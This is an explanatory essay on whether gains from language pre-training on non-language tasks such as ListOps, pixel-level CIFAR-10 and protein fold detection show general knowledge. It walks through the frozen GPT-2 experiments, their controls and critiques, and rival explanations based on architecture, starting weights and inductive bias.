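# Does transfer from language pre-training to unrelated tasks show general intelligence?

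## What pre-training and transfer are, and how transfer is tested

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Pre-training is this first round of learning, on a large body of data, before researchers train the network on the task they care about. That task can involve no words at all, such as recognizing photographs or classifying proteins. The pre-trained model often learns it faster or better than a network that starts from random numbers. Some researchers take this gain as a sign that text teaches general knowledge, while others think it has a much simpler cause.

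In *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines* (2021), Lu, Abbeel and colleagues described the experiment that most of the later argument is about. They took GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web text, and taught it to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They entered each photograph as a row of 1,024 gray values, one per pixel, from left to right and top to bottom. They kept nearly all of the network's internal numbers exactly as they were after the training on text.

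Transfer is the effect that training on one kind of data has on learning or performing another task. It can be negative, and measuring it requires comparison with a second network that didn't have that training. Researchers call a kind of data, such as text, images or protein sequences, a modality, so the photograph case is transfer across modalities.

### Inside the network

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2). The model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because the rest of the model would otherwise ignore word order.

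The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2. Each layer contains an attention part and a feed-forward part. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, called the transformer, for machine translation.

Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position $i$ the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, using three learned matrices. The output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of values:

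$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in the query. A position whose key matches the query well gets a large weight, so its value contributes more to the sum. The condition $j\le i$ means GPT-2 uses only the current and earlier positions. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs.

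The feed-forward part is a small two-layer network that works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to their input, so a layer adjusts the vectors it receives rather than replacing them. Layer norm keeps the numbers in a workable range by shifting and rescaling each vector to mean zero and standard deviation one. It then multiplies and shifts the result by learned amounts.

GPT-2's pre-training task is next-token prediction. The network assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying its predictions one token at a time,

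$$p(x_1,\dots,x_l)=\prod_{i=1}^{l} p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

and training raises that probability for real text. It does so in gradient steps. At each step the training program runs a small batch of examples, works out which way to nudge every adjustable number (every weight) to reduce the error, and nudges it. The learning rate sets the size of the nudge. Before the first step the weights have to hold something, and the usual choice is random initialization: small random numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.02 by default for GPT-2.

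Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a pre-trained network, using examples from the new task. Training from scratch starts from random weights and uses only the new task's examples. Researchers can also freeze part of a network, which means keeping that part's weights fixed during training.

### Getting pixels and proteins into a language model

GPT-2's embedding table has entries for pieces of words but not for grayscale pixel values, so Lu and colleagues replaced the network's input and output layers. *Learning Modality Knowledge Alignment for Cross-Modality Transfer* (2024) describes this arrangement as an embedder, a pre-trained body and a predictor, and only the body carries over from one modality to the other.

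The new input layer is a single matrix. For a gray pixel, it multiplies the brightness by 768 learned weights and adds 768 learned offsets, which gives a vector of the size the body expects. For proteins, which are chains of amino acids, the input at each position is a list of 25 entries, one for each type of amino acid, with a one for the type at that position and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this list by a matrix gives each type its own learned vector. A new output layer then converts the body's vector at the last position into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. The last position is a natural choice because it is the only one that can draw on the whole input.

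In their frozen model, Lu and colleagues trained the input and output layers, the position vectors and the layer norm parameters, and left all attention and feed-forward weights unchanged. With an image cut into 64 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, the trained parts make up 0.086% of the network's 124 million weights. This much-quoted figure depends on the task. An image fed in pixel by pixel needs 1,024 position vectors instead of 64, which raises the share to about 0.7% by the same arithmetic. A protein task with 1,195 classes needs about 918,000 weights in the output layer alone.

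Still, no trained part of this model combines two tokens. The input layer processes one pixel at a time and the output layer uses one position, so any comparison of pixels must happen in the attention layers, which learned from text. Freezing those layers fixes the matrices that produce queries and keys, but the weights $w_{ij}$ also depend on the incoming vectors, which training changes. Lu and colleagues describe training the input layer as "learning how to query the transformer."

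### The test tasks

Two tasks that recur in this literature come from the Long Range Arena, a benchmark that Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020) built to compare variants of attention. The computation that attention requires grows with the square of the input's length, and by 2020 researchers had proposed many variants that require less, each tested on different data. The benchmark gave them six common tasks, with inputs of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Besides the two described below, the tasks are judging film reviews character by character, deciding whether one scientific paper cites another, and, as two separate tasks, tracing a dashed path between two points in a small image and in a large one. *Long Range Arena* put pre-training out of scope because it aimed to compare inductive biases, which are whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others before it has any data from the task.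 Researchers still use the benchmark, and *Flexformer* (2026) tests a new attention variant on it.

ListOps asks for the value of a nested expression. Nangia and Bowman (2018), in *ListOps*, designed it to find out whether networks can learn to parse, and kept the arithmetic trivial on purpose: maximum, minimum, median, and a sum of which only the last digit counts. *Opening the Black Box* (2023) describes the standard way to solve one, which is to work outward from the innermost list. Take this short expression:

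`[SUM 3 [MIN 6 0 [MED 9 4 7]] 8]`

The median of 9, 4 and 7 is 7, so the list around it becomes the minimum of 6, 0 and 7, which is 0. What remains is 3 + 0 + 8, which makes 11, and keeping only the last digit gives the answer, 1. (A lazy solver could skip the median, since the 0 beside it already settles the minimum. Such shortcuts are common in ListOps, and a middling score need not mean that a network parses.)

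The Long Range Arena version lengthens the expressions to as many as 2,000 tokens. Guessing uniformly among the ten digits scores 10%, but a realistic baseline is probably higher. The maximum of a long list of random digits is usually 9 and the minimum is usually 0, so some answers are likely to be more common than others. Several quite different weak models in the published tables score 16 to 18%, about what a network would score by always giving the most common answer.

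Preprocessing matters too. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, found that the code released with Lu and colleagues' paper cut every expression off at 512 tokens and dropped the closing brackets, a fault that had only recently been fixed in the benchmark's own code. Without those brackets, `[MAX 1 [MIN 2 3] 4]` (which equals 4) and `[MAX 1 [MIN 2 3 4]]` (which equals 2) are the same input.

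CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, divided equally into ten classes. Networks built for images classify them easily. The Long Range Arena makes the task hard by removing color and flattening each picture into a single sequence, so that a pixel and the one directly below it are 32 positions apart and nothing in the input marks where a row ends. Tay and colleagues also feed in each brightness as one of 256 unrelated symbols, so the network has to learn that shade 200 is close to shade 201. Lu and colleagues feed in the brightness as a number, so their network doesn't have to learn this.

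Remote homology detection is a biology task in which a network must identify a protein's three-dimensional shape, or fold, from its sequence. Evolution can change the sequence almost beyond recognition while preserving the fold. *Evaluating Protein Transfer Learning with TAPE* (Rao, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) leaves whole evolutionary groups, called superfamilies, out of the training data, so a network cannot succeed by matching a test protein to a close relative.

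| Task | Input length | Training examples | Test examples | Classes | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long ListOps | up to 2,000 tokens | 96,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 as pixels | 1,024 pixels | 45,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 10% |
| Remote homology | varies with the protein | 12,312 | 718 | 1,195 | 0.08% |

The ListOps and CIFAR-10 sizes come from *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022), and the protein figures come from Rao and colleagues. The protein task has by far the fewest training examples per class, with about ten for each fold. Its test set is also small, at 718 proteins. At an accuracy near 10%, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a two-point gap between two networks could easily be luck.

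Lu and colleagues added some easier tasks: reading handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, restoring a string with half of its bits hidden, and comparing two short bit strings position by position (XOR).

### Four networks to compare

Researchers can start the network's body from pre-trained or random weights, then freeze it or train it. Rothermel and colleagues tested all four combinations on the same tasks, searching separately for the best learning rate each time.

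| | Body frozen | Everything trained |
|---|---|---|
| **Pre-trained weights** | frozen pre-trained | ordinary fine-tuning |
| **Random weights** | frozen random | training from scratch |

Comparing down a column isolates the effect of pre-training. In the frozen column, both networks have the same design and the same number of trainable weights, so any gap comes from the fixed weights. That gap could come from what the network learned from text or from simpler properties, such as the typical size of the weights in each layer. To separate these, Lu and colleagues added a control, a random network whose weights match the pre-trained ones in mean and spread, layer by layer. In the trained column, the comparison shows whether pre-training on text gives a better starting point than random weights when every weight can change during training on the task.

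Comparing the scores in the top row shows how much the body has to change to suit the new task. The frozen random network's score is a better baseline than chance for judging a frozen language model, because a transformer with random attention matrices still mixes information between positions, and the trained layers at either end can use the result.

Comparing a frozen pre-trained network with one trained from scratch is the most striking comparison and the hardest to interpret, because the networks differ in both their starting weights and their number of trainable weights. In Lu and colleagues' version, the networks sometimes also differed in size, since they took several of the from-scratch scores from other papers.

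None of the four can show that *language* was responsible. To test that, researchers have to pre-train another copy of the model on something else. Lu and colleagues tried both images and strings of bits.

### Three measures of gain

Final accuracy is the share of unseen test examples that a network classifies correctly after training. Rothermel and colleagues used a separate validation set to decide when to stop training, and averaged the results of three runs with different random seeds.

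Researchers usually measure learning speed in gradient steps, but they stop counting at different points. Lu and colleagues counted steps until a network stopped improving, so a network that settles early on a poor score can look fast. Rothermel and colleagues counted the steps each network took to match the performance of the frozen pre-trained network, so they had no speed for networks that never matched it. Neither count includes the steps used in pre-training.

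To find how many examples a network needs, researchers repeat the training on smaller and smaller portions of the data. Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, did this with the pixel images and the film reviews. They compared training from scratch with self-pretraining, in which a network first learns to fill in or continue the task's own inputs, with no outside data. If a pre-trained network reached 60% accuracy with 5,000 labeled images and a network trained from scratch needed 20,000, pre-training would save 15,000 labels at that accuracy, even if both networks scored the same on the full set.

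Learning in fewer steps is easy to confuse with learning from fewer examples. A network can go through the same 12,312 proteins hundreds of times, so longer training can make up for slow learning, but it doesn't add examples.

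## The case that transfer shows general knowledge

The general knowledge claim is that gains on unrelated tasks show that a model acquired general knowledge or reasoning from text. The claim grew out of the frozen GPT-2 experiment, although Lu and colleagues never made it in that form. Two years later, a group at the University of Osnabrück reported much larger gains and made the claim in nearly those words.

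### A frozen GPT-2 on seven tasks

Lu and colleagues guessed that attention layers trained on text would also work on other kinds of sequence. If so, researchers could train the layers once on text, which is plentiful, and reuse them elsewhere. To test this, they trained about 0.1% of GPT-2's weights on each task and compared the result with a transformer and an LSTM, both trained from scratch. An LSTM is an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running memory.

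| Task | Frozen GPT-2 | Transformer from scratch | LSTM from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100% | 100% | 60.9% |
| Bit XOR | 100% | 100% | 50.1% |
| ListOps | 38.4% | 38% | 17.1% |
| MNIST digits | 98.0% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 in patches | 72.1% | 70.3% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 as pixels | 38.6% | 42% | 11.7% |
| Remote homology | 12.7% | 9% | 12% |

The frozen network performs about as well as the transformer trained from scratch, and Lu and colleagues took this as support for the idea that the frozen network performs computation "agnostic to the modality." The result is striking because the only layers that could combine information from different pixels or amino acids were attention layers trained on text.

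The models differed in size, though, so their scores are hard to compare. The 72.1% on CIFAR-10 comes from a 36-layer GPT-2. The 12-layer version scored 68.2%, a little below the transformer trained from scratch, which had only three layers. Lu and colleagues kept that one small because large transformers trained on small datasets often fail to train or overfit, meaning that they memorize the training examples. On pixel images, a three-layer transformer trained from scratch got 70% of its training images right and 42% of new ones. The frozen GPT-2 scored about 38.5% on both, so it couldn't fit even the images it trained on.

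Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with the size of the language model, from 68.2% with 12 layers to 69.8% with 24 and 72.1% with 36. But frozen networks with random weights improved too, from 61.7% to 64.0% to 65.7%, so the advantage from pre-training on text stayed at about six points.

The LSTM's scores on the bit tasks look more like failed training than a limit of its design. Comparing two five-bit strings takes very little memory, yet the LSTM scored 50.1%, about the same as random guessing.

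### What the controls rule out

To test whether the results depended on pre-training on text, Lu and colleagues froze most of four other networks and trained the same small parts of each. Two had random weights, one using GPT-2's default settings and the other matching the mean and spread of the pre-trained network's weights. The third had been trained only on the bit memory task, and the fourth was a Vision Transformer pre-trained on a large collection of labeled photographs.

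| Task | Text | Random | Random, copied statistics | Bit memory | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100% | 75.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bit XOR | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ListOps | 38.4% | 34.3% | 37.4% | 35.4% | 37.4% |
| MNIST digits | 98.0% | 91.7% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10 in patches | 68.2% | 61.7% | 56.5% | 62.6% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10 as pixels | 38.6% | 36.1% | 33.1% | 36.7% | 43.0% |
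| Remote homology | 12.7% | 9.3% | 11.0% | 7.8% | 7.5% |

A transformer pre-trained on text beats one with default random weights on every task except XOR, where both score perfectly. Lu and colleagues called the gap considerable. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher writing in the Alignment Newsletter, was less impressed by its size. Most of the gains were 2 to 6 percentage points, and Shah thought a lot of the performance might come from the transformer's inductive bias.

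Shah's one exception was bit memory, with a gain of about 25 points. Half the bits of the target string are visible, so a network that copies those and guesses the rest scores 75%. The random network scored 75.8%, so it never learned to look up the stored string, while the pre-trained network did. But the random network with copied statistics also scored 100%, although it took only the typical size of the weights from the language model. It also came within about a point of the pre-trained network on ListOps and MNIST.

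Copying the statistics of GPT-2's weights failed on photographs. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 patches fell to 56.5%, below even default random weights and almost 12 points below the pre-trained network. Lu and colleagues concluded that better-scaled starting weights alone can't recover the benefits of language pre-training, though they allowed that future work on initialization might find otherwise. This is some of the best evidence in the paper for the general knowledge claim, because it ties the gain to the particular weights that GPT-2 learned. The 12-point gap should not all be credited to knowledge, however, because the default random network trailed the pre-trained one by 6.5 points.

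The results on photographs and bits are mixed evidence that text in particular helps. The Vision Transformer did best on both CIFAR-10 tasks and worst on proteins. Lu and colleagues suggested that text may suit proteins better because both consist of discrete units with a kind of "grammar." But the differences on proteins are small. The model trained on text got only about 24 more of the 718 test proteins right than the one with random weights, and the conference version, *Frozen Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Grover and colleagues, 2022), reports each accuracy from a single training run.

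Changing the architecture improved accuracy more than pre-training on text did. On CIFAR-10 patches, a frozen random LSTM scored 34.4%, a frozen random transformer 61.7% and the frozen GPT-2 68.2%, so about four-fifths of the total gain came from the architecture. The share was the same on ListOps, where the scores were 16.8%, 34.3% and 38.4%. Lu and colleagues then gave a 12-layer LSTM two other features of the transformer, position vectors and layers that add their output to their input. It reached 43.5% on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 16.7% on ListOps, which suggests that attention is the transformer's main advantage.

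Pre-training on text seems to help more when the network is shallow. Lu and colleagues kept only the first few layers of GPT-2, froze a random input layer, and trained just the output layer and layer norm on ListOps. With two layers, the pre-trained network scored 36% and a randomly initialized one scored 16%. With six layers, the scores were 38% and 35%. The pre-trained network apparently needs fewer layers to combine information across tokens, and a deep random network mostly catches up. When they trained only the output layer, 12 pre-trained layers scored 33%, while 12 random ones scored 17%, about what a network would get by always giving the most common answer. Another table in the same paper lists 15% for the pre-trained network in what looks like the same setup, so the 33% may depend on details of the training, which weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence for pre-training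 on text.

Pre-trained networks also learned most tasks in fewer gradient steps. The frozen GPT-2 needed about 500 steps to learn XOR, while the random network needed about 20,000. Pre-training made learning three times as fast on ListOps and twice as fast on pixel images, but no faster on CIFAR-10 patches or proteins.

Other language models gave uneven results. BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, matched GPT-2 on ListOps with 38.3%. T5 and Longformer, also pre-trained on text, scored 15.4% and 17.0%. Either these two models didn't learn to reason about nested lists from text, or that ability didn't carry over to this task.

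### What "universal computation" means

Lu and colleagues used "universal computation" to mean "the ability to learn representations for predictive learning across diverse modalities." In other words, the network can turn many kinds of input into vectors that help to predict an answer. This is much narrower than the sense in computer science, where a universal computer can run any program. A network could meet the definition without planning or storing any facts about the world. The definition doesn't mention general intelligence, and Lu and colleagues listed the restricted set of models and tasks as a limitation.

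Lu and colleagues made one comparison with the mind. Global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, describes a shared "blackboard" to which different parts of the brain send data, and they suggested that the frozen language model might play a similar role. They offered this as an analogy and did not test it. In a plain-language account of the work, they called the benefit of pre-training on language an open question.

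Some readers made bolder claims. DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, headlined its summary *Transformers Are Smarter Than You Think* and suggested that similar structures, or "grammars," "pervade the world." Lu and colleagues had used the word "grammar" for a hypothesis about proteins. The summary also described the comparison networks as fully fine-tuned GPT-2s, but they were transformers trained from scratch. That mistake makes the frozen model look better than it was, because fine-tuned GPT-2s would also have benefited from pre-training on text.

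### Larger gains and a larger claim

Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) made the full claim in *Investigating Pre-trained Language Models on Cross-Domain Datasets*, whose subtitle includes "a Step Closer to General AI". They described general AI as a machine that can simulate human cognitive abilities and solve a diverse set of problems, rather than one built for a specific task. They asked whether language models could do well on tasks with no direct link to language, which might imply that the models had gained general knowledge.

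This time they fine-tuned all the weights of four models. T5 and BART each have an encoder, which reads the whole input, and a decoder, which produces output one token at a time. BERT has only an encoder and GPT-2 only a decoder. For this comparison they used ListOps expressions of 200 to 500 tokens.

| Network | ListOps | CIFAR-10 as pixels |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 65.4% | 58.5% |
| BERT | 63.5% | 57.5% |
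| BART | 62.5% | 62.1% |
| GPT-2 | 43.2% | 62.0% |
| Average of the four | 58.7% | 60.2% |
| Best transformer from scratch | 39.5% | 44.2% |
| Average transformer from scratch | 29.0% | 41.0% |

These gains are far larger than those of the frozen GPT-2. Ballout and colleagues argued that pre-training on language must explain the improvement, because the four models share it but differ in design and in how they learned from text. They concluded that such pre-training "helps the models to acquire general knowledge."

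The headline comparison of 58.7% with 29.0% overstates the gap somewhat. The 29.0% is an average over many transformer variants from the Long Range Arena, including some that barely learned ListOps. Those variants also worked on longer expressions, of up to 2,000 tokens. Ballout and colleagues justified comparing results across lengths by noting that T5 scored 64.2% on the longer expressions, about a point less than on the shorter ones. T5 still leads the best transformer trained from scratch by about 26 points, but GPT-2 leads it by less than four.

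A bigger problem is that the networks trained from scratch differ from the pre-trained models in design and input as well as in starting weights. Agreement among the four pre-trained models therefore can't isolate the effect of text, because any other advantage they share, such as a better way of feeding in the data, would produce the same pattern.

Ballout and colleagues thought the input made a crucial difference. Lu and colleagues had built a new input layer, but Ballout and colleagues kept the language model's own embedding table. They entered each pixel's brightness as an integer, and the table supplied the vector that the model had learned for that number from text. Their fully fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 62.0% on pixel images, compared with 21.0% for Lu and colleagues' fully fine-tuned version. A mostly frozen T5-Small scored 54.1% on ListOps, compared with 15.4% for the frozen T5 in the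 earlier work.

Those comparisons are between two papers, so the embeddings were not the only difference. Lu and colleagues had unfrozen GPT-2 without adjusting the learning rate, which they admitted was suboptimal, and Rothermel and colleagues later showed how much the learning rate matters. If the embeddings do explain the jump, some of what transfers may be quite specific knowledge about numbers and symbols, learned from text. A model that has read many numbers has probably learned that 200 is close to 201, which the Long Range Arena networks had to work out from the images. ListOps is also more familiar to a language model when its digits, brackets and words like MAX have vectors learned from text.

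Model size raises another doubt. T5-Small has about 60 million weights and T5-Base 220 million, yet the smaller model scored only about a point lower on each task. Ballout and colleagues inferred that a small model can acquire similar general knowledge, though they also mentioned that the datasets may be too small for the extra weights to help. One could as easily infer that the tasks use something simple that both models have, since a larger language model normally learns more from text.

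On proteins, T5 reached 14.2%, compared with 9.0% for the transformer trained from scratch. Ballout and colleagues found this impressive given about ten training examples per fold. General knowledge would be most useful on this task because there is so little data to learn from. But the LSTM that Lu and colleagues listed for comparison got 12% with no pre-training.

### Does BERT reason through the lists?

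A high score doesn't show how a network reached its answers, so in *Opening the Black Box* the same group traced which tokens received the most attention in each layer of a fine-tuned BERT. In layers 5 and 6, digits mostly attended to the operator of their own list, as if the network had found where each list begins and ends. In layer 10, the tokens that received the most attention were often the answers to the inner lists, which the group compared to how a person simplifies an expression from the inside out.

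This is the most direct evidence that a pre-trained model solves ListOps by something like reasoning, but it has two gaps. First, the group fine-tuned BERT on 98,000 expressions before examining its internals. Without a randomly initialized BERT for comparison, we can't tell whether the model learned its strategy from text or from those expressions. Second, the clearest examples use operators such as MAX, MIN, FIRST and LAST, whose answer is always one of the digits in the list. A network can use attention to pick out that digit, whereas it would have to compute a sum.

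BERT scored 61.6% on ListOps, and *Opening the Black Box* attributes the shortfall to addition. Accuracy rose to 95.1% when FIRST and LAST replaced SUM and MED. The paper also tested BERT on expressions longer than the 20 to 50 tokens it was trained on. On the original task, BERT scored 68.0% at the training length, 47.2% at 50 to 200 tokens and 30.1% at 200 to 400. The paper counts this as generalization because it beats the 10% expected from uniform guessing. BERT did generalize somewhat, but someone who had learned the rules would lose much less accuracy on longer expressions.

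### Language as the structure of generalization

In *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization* (2021), the robotics researcher Eric Jang proposed an explanation for why text would teach a general skill. Jang borrowed a list of five skills from research on language models: recombining familiar parts, coping with longer inputs, swapping in equivalents, keeping the meaning of a part the same in any context, and handling exceptions to rules. Each has a counterpart in stacking blocks. A robot may have to build a new arrangement, build a taller stack, use a block of a new color, ignore objects across the room, or handle a cylinder, which won't stack like a cube.

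From this Jang concluded that the structure of language is the structure of generalization, or, more boldly, "Language is generalization is cognition." If so, a model that has learned language has already learned to generalize, and engineers could "bolt on" that skill to a robot or vision system. Jang called the frozen GPT-2 result "wildly exciting" because it suggested that training on more text might improve generalization without more data from the task itself.

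Jang's second piece of evidence was a robot that put a bottle in a tray, though it had never trained on that task or seen the two objects together. The robot received its instructions as vectors from a pre-trained language model. The result demonstrates well what language can add to robotics, but the robot was following a sentence, while the frozen GPT-2 got only pixels, bits or amino acids, so the two cases support different claims. Most of GPT-2's test examples also resembled its training examples, and Jang's five skills matter most when the test examples are unlike the training examples.

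*To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization* also addresses an objection from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called GPT-2 a model of how people use words, not of ideas. Jang replied that a word's meaning is just its use. Even if he is right, this does not settle whether a model that has learned how words are used has learned anything about protein folds.

Jang predicted with 70% confidence that, within five years, a leading model on a vision benchmark that involves no language would use knowledge from internet-scale text. The five years end this month, December 2026. The prediction tests the theory only loosely, because a vision model could fulfill it by using a language model just to describe the categories.

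An earlier essay, Jang's *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021), is sometimes cited in the same discussions. Jang argued that large amounts of diverse data matter more than clever model biases, mainly to support replacing reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) with supervised learning. The essay gives a reason to expect broad abilities from broad data, but it isn't about transfer from text to other modalities.

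The writer Gwern linked that essay under *Transformer language models are doing something more general*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous Numendil (2022). Numendil started from the frozen GPT-2 result and similar findings, including one that pre-training on Wikipedia helps with control tasks, and proposed that well-trained transformers all end up in the same small region of possible weights, whatever their task. If so, a model trained from scratch would spend most of its training steps reaching that region and relatively few learning the task, while a pre-trained language model would start there.

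Numendil marked the post as speculative and also guessed that today's models contain a much smaller, more efficient architecture. Numendil reasoned that a simple and efficient learner must exist because children learn to speak without reading terabytes of text, and the human genome is too small to encode complex mental mechanisms. The frozen experiments can't test the idea about a shared region, because freezing prevents most of the weights from changing. A proper test would compare the weights of fully trained networks.

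The best reply came from a commenter, DanArmak, who argued that if what a model learns from text also works in unrelated domains, it can't be specific to language, and other data should be able to teach it. Researchers may just have found it in text first. This is also a problem for Jang, because a skill that appears equally in sentences and stacks of blocks gives language no special role. Another commenter, Hastings, distinguished slow learning by gradient steps from the quick learning a language model does from a few examples in its prompt, and asked whether the quick kind extends to tasks unlike anything in the training data. The experiments on images and proteins all used gradient steps, so they don't show whether it does.

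### The argument step by step

Nobody in this debate set the argument out formally. A fair reconstruction goes like this:

1. Networks pre-trained on text do better than networks without that training on ListOps, pixel images and protein folds.
2. They do better because of something they learned from text.
3. What they learned is general knowledge or reasoning, such as the ability to work through nested structure.
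4. Knowledge that helps on three such different tasks will help on a wide range of others.
5. A system whose knowledge helps on a wide range of tasks is closer to general intelligence.
6. So pre-training on text brings AI closer to general intelligence.

Experiments can settle premises 1 and 2, given the right controls. Premises 3 and 4 go from "helps on three tasks" to "general knowledge", and a higher score isn't enough to justify that step. Ballout and colleagues justified it by what each dataset was designed to test. ListOps was designed to test hierarchical reasoning, so they inferred that a model that improves on it must have learned hierarchical reasoning. But a model can improve on a test without using the ability the test was designed to measure. BERT, for example, got well over half of its ListOps answers right even though it couldn't add.

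Three tasks are also a small sample for predicting success on a wide range of others. In all three, a network receives one sequence, chooses from a fixed set of answers and trains on thousands of labeled examples, even though the tasks look very different to a person. Writing a plan or learning a game from its rules would differ more from these tasks than they differ from each other.

The experimental setup matters for premise 5, which moves from general knowledge to general intelligence. Ballout and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each task. The copy that evaluates lists can't classify proteins, so each copy is a specialist, which they had contrasted with general AI. A defender can answer that the shared pre-trained model is general because it makes new specialists easier to train. That is reasonable, but it turns the claim into one about learning, so the evidence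 would have to show how quickly the model learns new tasks and from how little data.

The word "general" changes meaning in this argument. When Lu and colleagues wrote that attention mechanisms were "general enough" for fairly arbitrary inputs, they meant the kinds of data the layers can process. In "general knowledge" the word describes what a model has learned, and in "general intelligence" it describes the range of problems a system can solve. A system can be general in one of these senses but not the others. For example, a sorting program works equally well on names, prices and dates, but it contains no knowledge of people or money and can only sort.

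### How far a gain should move belief

The argument doesn't have to be airtight to count for something. Ballout and colleagues often wrote that their results "hint" at general knowledge, and evidence can raise the probability of a claim without proving it. How much it does so depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule gives the update, with $G$ for the general knowledge claim and $E$ for the evidence:

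$$\frac{P(G\mid E)}{P(\text{not }G\mid E)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(E\mid G)}{P(E\mid\text{not }G)}$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives the claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a gain on an unrelated task has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.8 if one of its rivals is true. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so seeing the gain moves the odds to 1 to 8 and belief in the claim to about 11%. Belief barely changes because the gain was almost as likely under the rivals. If its probability under the rivals were only 0.1, the ratio would be 9, the odds would become even, and belief would rise to 50%.

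How much a result supports general knowledge also depends on how many rival explanations it counts against. Suppose there are two rivals, equally likely at the start, and the result has a probability of 0.1 under one and 0.9 under the other. The average is 0.5, so belief in general knowledge rises only from 10% to about 17%, even though the result counts strongly against one rival. The CIFAR-10 control with copied statistics is a similar case. It counts against the idea that the size of the starting weights explains everything, but hardly at all against the idea that text taught the network some simple, reusable operation.

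We also can't simply multiply the ratios for every model and task. Ballout and colleagues tested four models and reported eight comparisons, but if a better input format explains T5's gain on pixel images, it probably explains BERT's too. The second result would then add little evidence to the first.

Choosing the probabilities honestly is hard once the result is known. In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah was unsure what one should have predicted for the frozen GPT-2, and found two opposing arguments plausible. Training on realistic data might give a network slightly better "patterns of thought," in which case one would expect small gains. But attention learned from language might instead discard information that another task needs, in which case one would expect the method to fail.

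## The case that architecture and starting weights explain the gains

The main rival to the general knowledge claim gives text a much smaller role. On this view, a transformer can already learn patterns in almost any kind of sequence, and pre-training mainly gives it good starting weights for further training. Pre-training could then help GPT-2 with photographs or proteins without teaching it anything that applies to them.

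If architecture and starting weights explain the gains, untrained transformers should manage simple tasks. Starting weights set by a formula, or by training on meaningless data, should produce much of the gain that language pre-training does. That gain should also shrink when the comparison network starts from better weights.

### Why every learner needs a bias

Many rules fit any set of examples. After 0, 1, 0, 1, the next digit is 0 if the pattern continues and 1 if it doesn't, and the data are consistent with both. A learner that predicts 0 does so because of its inductive bias.

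In 1996 David Wolpert proved a "no free lunch" theorem about such choices. Take a finite set $X$ of inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, and let a learner train on the labels of some subset $S$. Write $f$ for one of the $2^{|X|}$ possible ways to label all the inputs, and $h_f$ for the rule that the learner produces when $f$ supplies the training labels. Then every learner satisfies

$$\frac{1}{2^{|X|}}\sum_{f}\;\frac{1}{|X\setminus S|}\sum_{x\notin S}\mathbf{1}[h_f(x)=f(x)]=\frac{1}{2}.$$

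Averaged over all possible labelings, a learner's accuracy on new inputs is exactly 50%. For any new input $x$, we can pair each labeling with the one that differs from it only at $x$. Both give the learner the same training labels, so it makes the same prediction for $x$, which is right for one labeling and wrong for the other. A learner that always predicts the opposite of the pattern in its training data therefore does as well, on average, as one that follows the pattern. By a related theorem, every learner does badly on some task that another learner solves perfectly.

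Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, objected to the common use of these theorems as a reason to design a special learner for each domain. The theorems average over all labelings with equal weight, they argued, and nearly all labelings are noise. They made this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-k+1}$ programs of at most $n-k$ bits, so at most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ of the strings have a program at least $k$ bits shorter than the string itself. For $k=20$, that is about one string in 500,000. Real data belong to this rare group. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of CIFAR-10 far below the length of a plain list, even counting the size of the network.

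Neural networks seem to favor simple patterns too. Goldblum and colleagues turned rows of tables, such as records of flight delays, into images with one pixel per column, and trained a small image network on them. The network's design assumes that neighboring pixels belong together, which isn't true of such tables, yet it did well on new rows. They also had untrained GPT-2 networks generate strings of ten binary tokens. Strings that repeat a short unit came out exponentially more often than others, and the pre-trained GPT-2 had an even stronger preference for them. (Complexity in this test was just the length of the repeating unit. An untrained GPT-2 tends to repeat itself, which is a modest kind of simplicity.)

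This suggests how transfer could occur between domains that share no content. Text and photographs both contain repetition, and in both, nearby elements tend to be related. If training on text strengthens a network's bias toward such patterns, that bias should help with images too. The theorem also implies that a bias that helps on some tasks must hurt on others. Goldblum and colleagues noted that transformers use a fixed amount of computation on each input and fail on some simple problems with recursive structure. ListOps has recursive structure because its lists are nested.

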